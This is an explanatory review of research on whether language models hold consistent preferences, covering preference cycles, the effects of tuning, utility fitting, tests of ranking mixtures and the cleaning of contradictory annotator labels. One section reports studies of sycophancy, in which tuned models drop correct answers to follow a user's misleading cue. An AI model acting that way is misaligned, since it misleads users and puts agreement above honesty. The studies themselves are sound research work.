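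The same models did badly on other tests. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but Buchanan and Foster found that position also affects choices between nearly equal ones. Adding a third portfolio worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, the twelve models' averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

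Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, found a similar contrast when four small open models recommended films. They violated transitivity in 5% to 13% of tests, but contraction consistency in 37% to 65%. Under contraction consistency, a model that picks a film from a long list should still pick it from a shorter list that includes it. The gap is partly because this rule is easier to break by chance. Random choices violate transitivity in 25% of triples, but a random pick from a shortlist of three would miss the original choice two-thirds of the time.

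Models can also contradict themselves when weighing prices. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), models advised people with different incomes on whether to vote for a tax that would benefit a watershed, the area of land that drains into a river. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the person earned $75,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued a whole region less than a local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every scored comparison of this kind, and at $3,000 a year they recommended voting yes 0% and 8% of the time, respectively.

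### Before and after tuning

All the results so far come from already-tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning created these contradictions, reduced them or had no effect on them. Finding out would require running the same test on the same model before and after tuning. There is little evidence of this kind. The before-and-after studies described here measure related problems, such as being swayed by irrelevant details, and none counts preference cycles.

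Pretrained models often continue a question instead of answering it, so *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities these models gave to each possible answer. For tuned models, it mostly used the text the models wrote.

One of the biases they tested was the certainty effect, closely related to the Allais paradox. A model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by four, so under the independence axiom the preference should stay the same. The bias score is the increase in the share of choices for the $3,000 option when it becomes certain. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version with instruction tuning and 0.67 for a version that also had RLHF. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction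 tuning. T5's increase from 0.09 to 0.17 was not statistically significant.

Results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular. After instruction tuning, T5's score rose from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy resembled the cheaper product, but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 when it resembled the more expensive one. The original GPT-3 had a severe position bias before any tuning, almost always picking the last option whatever the products were. The GPT-3 comparisons are also hard to interpret because OpenAI had not published exactly how the versions differed.

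A later paper, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), separated the effect of the tuning data from that of pretraining. It tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Tuning didn't always strengthen the biases. OLMo's score for the certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13 in its original tuned version, the opposite direction from T5's. The paper's own tuning trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, but fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

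RLHF can also make a model less sensitive to some changes in a question's text and more sensitive to others. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared Llama 2 models with their RLHF-tuned chat versions on survey questions. The chat versions generally reacted less to the kinds of wording that bias people's answers, but more to other changes. In 23 of the 29 settings where these other changes significantly affected both versions, the effect was larger in the chat version.

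The largest differences appear in a test of misleading hints. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of pretrained and tuned models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but followed the cue when it was present. Llama-3.1-8B did this 11 times before tuning and about 5,950 times after. Three other model families showed similar jumps, but the count for Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 5,580 to about 3,680. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining data, which may be why its pretrained version behaved differently.

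Because these are counts rather than rates, part of the gap may arise because a pretrained model that gets fewer of the original questions right has fewer correct answers to abandon. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a more gradual change in Llama-3.1-8B. The internal components that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer existed before tuning. Tuning amplified them and left the components that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged.

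Some developers also release a copy of the model from each stage of tuning, so researchers can see when a change happens. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these copies to trace a bias towards harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat through instruction tuning and jumped when DPO began. It hardly changed in OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same stages. The Instruct model's DPO data consisted of ranked chat replies, while the Think model's data paired a strong model's reasoning with a weak one's, so the content of the comparisons seems to have mattered more than the method. Researchers could use the same copies to count cycles and order effects at each stage.

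## Whether a single ranking lies behind a model's choices

A model that follows a single ranking but makes occasional errors will still produce some preference cycles, so a cycle doesn't prove that the model has no ranking. Cycles could also come from a model that switches between several rankings, or from one that judges each pair of options separately, with no ranking. Removing the contradictions requires knowing which of these is the cause. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers removes occasional errors, but it can't recover a ranking if the model doesn't have one.

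### Fitting a utility function to 500 outcomes

The best-known case for a single ranking comes from *Utility Engineering*. The researchers wrote or gathered 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that causes global devastation, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but by default the researchers compared only about 9,000, choosing new pairs that were likely to be informative. They sampled 20 answers per pair, 10 with the outcomes in each order.

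They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. In a model of this kind, every option has a score, but random noise shifts that score each time the chooser considers the option, and the option with the higher total wins. *Utility Engineering* uses a Thurstonian version, in which each option's utility follows a bell curve with its own average μ and its own variance σ²:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

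Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so A wins 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it gives Φ(0.5), or 69%. The option with the higher average is the favourite whatever the variances are, so the averages determine the ranking.

If a ranking like this lies behind the choices, the fitted utilities should predict answers on pairs left out of the fit. They predicted GPT-4o's more frequent choice on 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated random chooser. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with a correlation of 0.76. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. GPT-4o's figure is about 2.5%, if the paper's logarithms are to base 10. The paper describes these as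 effects of scale, but its plots use MMLU scores rather than parameter counts.

*Utility Engineering* also found that in more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. The researchers then trained simple predictors, called probes, to estimate utilities from a model's internal activations. The probes were near chance for Llama-3.2-1B, but for the largest Llama model they explained its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. More capable models also had more similar utilities to one another. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If so, much of the ranking would predate instruction tuning and RLHF.

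The paper draws some large conclusions from this. One figure contrasts an "existing view", in which AI preferences are random and meaningless, with the finding that they derive from "coherent value systems". The same figure includes the claims that utility maximisation shapes AI outputs and that AIs are "acquiring their own goals and values".

The results rule out random and meaningless preferences, but this is a weak test because many of the 500 outcomes are so far apart that a model could compare them correctly with only a rough sense of good and bad. The remaining 8% of GPT-4o's pairs could be close calls or serious contradictions, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. The evidence for utility maximisation is also weaker. Llama-3.1-8B named its highest-utility option only 36.6% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, although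 more capable models generally did so more often.

### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. A coherent chooser should also behave predictably when an option changes. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is a better version of A, the model should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers A+ to A, A to B and B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

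The researchers took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step "ladder". In one example on the project's website, the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is the fourth step. The first step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the seventh is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

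Badly written ladders would make models look incoherent, so GPT-5.5 checked each ladder. The first two checks required it to put the seven shuffled steps in the intended order and to choose the better of two steps at least 95% of the time. The third tested whether each step changed only the intended feature. Of 146 ladders, 100 remained after all three checks. The third check was lenient because ladders with inconclusive results could stay in. Only nine ladders clearly passed it, while 115 had inconclusive results.

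Each step then faced the same 30 comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair. This gives a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and comparison statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

p(step 1) ≤ p(step 2) ≤ … ≤ p(step 7)

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, or 62.8% excluding the one pretrained model that had not been tuned. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but they did not reliably favour the better step more when each was compared with something else.

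GLM-4.5, for instance, had to choose between a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death. Its preference for happiness dropped between the third and fourth steps, and again between the sixth and seventh. Wording could partly explain the first drop, because the fourth step is the short original sentence and its neighbours are much longer.

These are the shares of curves that never fell, for the six models that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on:

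| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller and older model, scored 60.0%. The researchers suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model's preferences more coherent, but they did not test this. Three sizes from one family are too few to overturn a trend across 23 models, especially since *Utility Engineering* included much weaker models and measured something else. The ladders do show that a capable recent model can fail often.

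*Incoherent Values?* also provides a rare comparison of a model before and after tuning. The pretrained version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, and the tuned version with reasoning off scored 79.5%. Tuning may therefore have removed many contradictions, though it left others. But the two scores are hard to compare because the researchers read the pretrained model's answers from its token probabilities instead of sampling replies. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so if the curves used unrounded probabilities, the pretrained model would fail on tiny dips that a count out of 20 would hide. The upward trend was statistically significant on 87% of the pretrained model's curves, more than for all but one of the tuned configurations, which also suggests that most of its dips were small.

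### When a dip is only noise

The pass mark is very strict. If a model picks one step in 10 of 20 trials and the next step in 9, the whole curve fails. Even if a model's true preference for two neighbouring steps were the same, at 80%, and all trials were independent, the second step would come out lower about 42% of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer it with further measures. To each set of win rates they fitted the closest curve that never falls or never rises, which explained about 93% of the variation on average. A test for an ordered trend was significant for 77% of the curves. They also used each ladder's steps to predict choices left out of the fit, and the true steps gave better predictions than shuffled ones for 95% of the combinations of model and ladder.

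These results show that models respond to the improvements, but not that the dips are larger than chance would produce. If anything, one would expect a smooth curve to fit closely when most failures are small. The appendix of *Incoherent Values?* defines a more direct check, which resamples the trials to see whether noise could explain a dip, but the paper reports no values for it.

The experiment's settings also weaken the noise objection. All trials used a temperature of zero, so the model always chooses its most probable token. Ten repeats of the same prompt should therefore mostly give the same answer, with only small variations caused by hardware or, for reasoning models, by differences in their reasoning. This makes the 20 trials closer to two observations, one for each order. Many of the dips may be reversals in one of the orders, which more repeats would not remove, but the reported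 averages don't show how many.

The score can also be too high. A model passes with a flat curve if it rejects the ladder option at every step, or if it always picks the first option and so chooses the ladder option in exactly half the trials at each step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the table, but its average curve was notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its curves had a significant upward trend.

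Differences between topics don't settle the matter either. With reasoning off, an average of 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would have spread evenly across topics, and that models are reproducing real disagreements in their training data. But noise has more effect when options are close in value, and how close they are may vary by topic. The personal freedom result also comes from only three ladders.

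### Strong stochastic transitivity

A dip doesn't have to create a cycle. If a model picks A over B in 90% of trials and A+ over B in 85%, it prefers both to B. But if it also prefers A+ to A, it breaks a stricter rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons:

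P(A beats C) ≥ max(P(A beats B), P(B beats C))

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The rule then requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. A result of 65% would still put A ahead, so there would be no cycle, but it would be 15 percentage points below that minimum. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a specific figure of about 90%.

The rule follows from any random utility model in which the noise is independent and equally strong for every option. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the largest of the three. Because the noise is equally strong for each option, A should beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C. Chawla and colleagues used this rule to test whether random error around one ranking could explain language models' contradictions, without assuming a particular distribution for the noise.

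They gave seven open models all 1,225 pairs from each of four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people judged such dilemmas.

For each model and task, the researchers ordered the items by average win rate against all the others. For every triple in this order, they recorded how far the third win rate fell short of what the rule requires, then averaged the shortfalls. Some shortfall is inevitable because win rates from a limited number of samples are imprecise. To estimate how much to expect, they fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win rates into a win probability. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They simulated 1,000 sets of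 answers from it and measured the shortfall in each.

The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in all 28 combinations of model and task. This held when the researchers analysed each of the four wordings and two orders separately, so mixing different prompts can't be the whole explanation. The excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically detectable but hardly matters in practice.

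Some violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

### What the test rules out

Unequal noise can break strong stochastic transitivity even when there is only one ranking. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A's variance is 8.5 while the other two have variances of 0.5. A then beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time, less than the 84% that strong stochastic transitivity requires. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows unequal noise because it gives each option its own variance, so Chawla and colleagues go too far when they present their result as evidence against all random utility models, including that one.

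Such a model can't produce a true cycle in the win probabilities, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Unless it is a sampling accident, the cycle between the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore stronger evidence against a single ranking than the average shortfall is.

The option labels are another possible source of violations. Each label was a random letter, and the published algorithm draws two letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every wording, order and repeat. If a model favours some letters, the same item in that pair benefits every time. No ranking of the items could account for this effect, and analysing each wording and order separately would not remove it.

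### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several rankings, each internally consistent, and that its answers vary in which ranking they follow. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 60% of its answers and B, C, A in the other 40%. B always beats C, and A beats B 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would therefore require A to beat C every time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Other combinations of rankings can produce cycles in the pooled choices, as can happen in majority voting.

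The researchers describe this with a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings:

P(A beats B) = Σ πₖ × (αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × Pₖ(A beats B))

For each answer, the model is assumed to pick ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin to choose between the two options with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores, which gives Pₖ. The coin toss accounts for responses stating that the model can't decide and is choosing at random.

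To summarise the result, the researchers calculate an effective number of rankings, which takes account of how often the model uses each one. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while two used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4. A dagger marks the fits that did not converge properly, so those numbers are unreliable:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
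|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In nine of the 28 cases, one ranking is enough, or very nearly enough, to explain the model's choices. Four fits failed to converge, and the other 15 point to more than one ranking. Estimates near the maximum of five rankings deserve some caution, because in tests on simulated data the method recovered the details less accurately when the data contained five.

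On the moral dilemmas, the rankings sometimes look like recognisable values. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which puts saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The votes of people in the original experiment split into three rankings. The main one, with a weight of 59%, resembles Gemma 4 31B's, while another, with 26%, favours saving doctors and executives instead. Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings match neither of these two human rankings.

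However, a model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models seemed to have several rankings of cities by population, even though that question has a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning that the model is unsure about particular cities and its mistakes about them follow a pattern.

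A mixture has more adjustable numbers than a single ranking, so it will usually fit the same data better even if the extra rankings aren't real. The researchers therefore fitted it to four-fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the answers on the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as one ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. A habit of favouring certain letters couldn't produce this improvement, because the letters drawn for one pair carry no information about those drawn for another. The evidence for several rankings is weaker on jokes and city populations, where the gain was small or absent even though the mixture had found more than one ranking for five models on jokes and four on cities.

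A single ranking in the table also doesn't mean that the model was consistent. OLMo 3 7B has one ranking of half-lives, but its answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by 7.7 percentage points more than random error would predict, one of the largest excesses in the study. Gemma 4 31B's excess on moral dilemmas was 3.3 points. Neither equal noise around one ranking nor a mixture of rankings accounts for the contradictions in these cases. Part of the cause may be errors tied to particular pairs, or noise that affects related items together. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these effects from multiple rankings.

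It is also unclear whether a model ever follows one of these rankings for long. Every comparison was a separate prompt, and the mixture uses only the total wins for each pair, pooled over wordings and orders. Some of the rankings could therefore reflect differences between the prompts. For example, half of the joke prompts told the model it was a professional comedian. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the rankings in models' written reasoning or internal activations.

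### Why reasoning now seems to help

Liu and colleagues found that asking for written reasoning made older models less transitive, but in *Incoherent Values?* reasoning improved five of the six models in the table. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models from several families satisfied the four axioms of expected utility more often when they could reason before answering.

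Their closer study of Qwen3-4B suggests one way this might work. Asked to choose between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, a model can calculate that the gamble is worth $10 on average. Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched from the certain amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger. If a model reduces every option to the same kind of number, its preferences can't form a cycle unless it makes arithmetic mistakes. Summaries have no such number, so a model's standards may shift between comparisons, as Liu and colleagues suspect.

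Training is probably part of the difference too. The older models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained many models with reinforcement learning on problems where a program checks the final answer, which rewards reasoning that reaches the correct answer. This might teach a model to apply one standard throughout and notice its own mistakes. But none of these experiments isolates that effect. For its reasoning runs, *Incoherent Values?* turned on the models' built-in reasoning and also changed the prompt to request careful reasoning.

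The studies also used different measures. The ladder experiment pooled both orders of the options, while Liu and colleagues' transitivity scores probably relied on one. Reasoning may therefore have lowered those scores partly by weakening a habit of choosing by position, which had hidden cycles. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning switched off also differs from an older model that never had it. Its developer may have optimised it mainly for answering after reasoning, so part of the rise from 25.3% to 58.2% could reflect an unusually poor starting point.

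Reasoning training doesn't guarantee consistency either. GLM-4.5's score fell by about nine points with reasoning on. DeepSeek-R1 14B is a version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained on the reasoning of a much larger model, and Chawla and colleagues tested it alongside Qwen's standard tuned version. The excess shortfall was smaller for the reasoning model on three tasks, including half-lives, where it was 2.1 percentage points instead of 5.5. On moral dilemmas it was about twice as large, at 7.8 points instead of 3.9. The two differ in other parts of their tuning as well, but the result fits the idea that reasoning helps most where it can apply an agreed standard. (Jokes are an exception, since the reasoning model did better on those too.)

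Even the choices that Tak and colleagues describe as more rational are odd in places. Qwen3-4B's selling price for an object was lower than the price it would pay to buy one. It also required a smaller bonus for a longer wait for payment, although the larger Qwen3-8B mostly did not. Qwen3-8B's reasoning wavered on an easy choice between $20 and $30, alternating between taking the larger sum and replying "Indifferent" on the grounds that it couldn't actually receive money.

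The same study shows how much a prompt can change a model's preferences. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to act as if it felt fear, the model almost never gambled, whatever the odds, but its score on the axioms fell only modestly. A model can therefore be fairly consistent within each context and still have different preferences in different contexts. A single utility function pooled over all the contexts would obscure those differences.

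### What each explanation means for a remedy

If a model's contradictions are random errors around a single ranking, repeating each question works well. Suppose a model goes against its ranking in 20% of answers, independently each time. Single answers then produce cycles in 16% of triples. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 6% and cycles to about 5%. Developers could also train the model towards these majority answers, so that users wouldn't need to ask five times.

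If a model had a single ranking, developers could also change it directly. *Utility Engineering* did this by further training Llama-3.1-8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played characters with profiles from US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that training can change which options a model prefers, but not that it makes the preferences less contradictory.

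If a model follows one ranking in 60% of answers and another in 40%, averaging more answers only measures that split more precisely. The average may look stable, but a user usually gets one answer, which could follow either ranking. Averages can also make models look more alike than they are. On the moral dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, but Chawla and colleagues found that some of the separate rankings within them disagree.

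Training such a model towards its average would make its answers more uniform by suppressing the less common view. This may be right for a factual question like Denver's population, if the more common view is correct. In DeepSeek-R1 14B it isn't, because the model's main ranking places the city 22 positions too low. On a moral question, someone has to decide whether the less common view should be removed. A developer might prefer to keep both views and have the model state which values it is applying, or let users specify them.

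Neither averaging repeated answers nor separating mixed rankings would fix a contradiction that recurs every time the model compares a particular pair of options. When OLMo 3 7B compares half-lives, averaging would leave such errors in place, and the fitted mixture contains no second ranking to separate out. Removing the errors would require either correct answers for those pairs or a training signal that compares the model's answers across pairs.

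## Contradictory labels and the repair of preference data

A tuned model may contradict itself because it learns from annotators' contradictory choices. Liu and colleagues propose this hypothesis, noting that annotators typically agree with one another on only 60% to 80% of preference labels. If they are right, developers could make models more consistent by cleaning the labels, without changing the training method.

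### Answers without a settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't record a preference. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, because the task requires an answer. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and may reach a different conclusion the next time. Ghafouri and colleagues call these constructed preferences. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings.

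A single label looks the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in what a model could learn from them. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a model can reasonably learn, while a non-attitude gives the model nothing to learn.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how stable such choices are by having ten people compare pairs of answers and judge the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer "slightly better", they repeated the choice in only 17 of 29 cases, or 59%. By subtraction, they repeated it in 34 of the other 46, or 74%. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with people changing their minds mostly about close calls.

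People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two answers and then explain why. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". This suggests that people's reasons for their original choices were not firmly held, though it doesn't prove that the choices were arbitrary.

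### Similar prompts that deserve different scores

In most preference datasets, annotators never answer the same question twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies. The other collection comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

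Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs and, in the appendix, that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. These much higher figures seem to come from a wider set of pairs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

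Many of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs aren't contradictions. In 70 of them, the annotator had scored two different answers to the same prompt, and one answer may have been better. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model.

The prompts in PluriHarms often differ by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. The 673 pairs of ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed come from just seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of these pairs to be equivalent and expected one prompt to be more harmful than the other in each of the remaining four. For example, one prompt is a question about how a school records grades, and the other is about what personal details the school keeps about pupils.

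In 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent cases, the annotator gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researcher also considered more harmful. So 44% of the inconsistencies are differences that a careful annotator should show. (This count uses the definitions in the paper's appendix, since those in its main text would imply more large differences than the paper found.)

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On these, 16.7% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0. Even here, people might reasonably see a difference that the researcher didn't, since the average score was 15 points higher for one wording than the other.

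The 44 exact repeats in PRISM are harder to explain away. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as apparent mistakes in doing the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. However, their classification depended partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The 44 cases also exclude repeats with similar scores, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

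### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's scores:

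inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

If an annotator's scores for privacy prompts have a variance of 300, and random sets have an average variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a lower ratio as a sign of greater consistency. But themes contain both mild and severe requests, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them can also get a high ratio.

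The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew samples of five. They called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with sampling from all the annotators, sampling from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and sampling from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150 prompts. Removing only the less consistent half changes 17 verdicts, or 11.3%.

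Some of those changes would probably happen with any division of the annotators, because close verdicts can depend on who is in the sample. The paper doesn't report results for a random split. Its stronger result is that the more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average, so the two groups differ in more than random error.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their results therefore concern the quality of labels, not whether bad labels cause a model's contradictions.

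### Rebuilding the labels from a ranking

Liu and colleagues tried to address contradictory labels with a method called REPAIR. It turns an annotated set of comparisons into a ranking, then replaces the original labels with new ones that follow the ranking.

Suppose annotators have compared four summaries of the same text. They preferred A to B, B to C, C to A, A to D and B to D. The first three choices form a cycle, and nobody compared C with D. REPAIR starts by giving each summary a win-loss rate:

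win-loss rate = (wins − losses) / comparisons

| Summary | Wins | Losses | Win-loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The ranking is therefore A and B tied, then C, then D. REPAIR then labels every pair that the ranking separates: A over C, B over C, A over D, B over D and C over D. This reverses the label "C over A", drops "A over B" because of the tie, and adds "C over D".

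The repaired data has a commutativity score of 100%, so it presumably lists each pair in both orders, which makes ten questions here. An optional final step doubles the total to 20 by adding the opposite of each question, such as "Which summary is worse?", with the opposite answer.

REPAIR can also damage labels that contain no contradiction. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, the win-loss rates are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the method discards the label "B over C" because B and C tie. It can even reverse such a label. Suppose X loses to two strong summaries but beats Y, and Y beats a weak one. X's rate is −0.33 and Y's is 0, so the repaired data ranks Y above X.

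This happens because win-loss rates don't account for the strength of the opponents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't use indirect comparisons. They also tested two methods that do, Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry scores. Both gave slightly better results than win-loss rates, although Elo ratings depend on the order in which the comparisons are processed and Bradley–Terry scores tend to separate items that should tie.

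### What the Llama experiment shows

The main test used Summarize from Feedback, a dataset in which people compared summaries. The original labels had few cycles, so Liu and colleagues flipped 10% of them at random to simulate noise. They then tuned three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on the flipped labels, one on the repaired labels, and one on the repaired labels with opposite questions added. They tested these and the original model on 200 texts:

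| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity (sets of five) | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| 10% of labels flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, with opposite questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement in transitivity and commutativity came from tuning on the flipped labels, before any repair. This tuning raised transitivity by 10.8 percentage points and commutativity by 18.2. Repairing the labels added another 3.5 and 2.8 points, respectively. The model became more transitive than its training data, in which 87.6% of five-item sets had no cycle.

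This is what we would expect if the contradictions in the labels are random noise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply copy them. Suppose 90% of the labels for a certain kind of comparison favour the better summary and 10% favour the worse one. The training loss is lowest when the model gives the better summary a probability of 0.9. If the model always picks the more probable summary, the noise lowers its confidence without changing its choices. The noise would matter more if the model sampled its choice from these probabilities, because it would then pick the worse summary 10% of the time.

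Negation invariance, by contrast, stayed at about 61% after both kinds of tuning and rose to 87.9% only when the training data included opposite questions. Even with cleaner labels for the original question, a model that had learned which of two summaries is better still often gave an inconsistent answer when asked which is worse.

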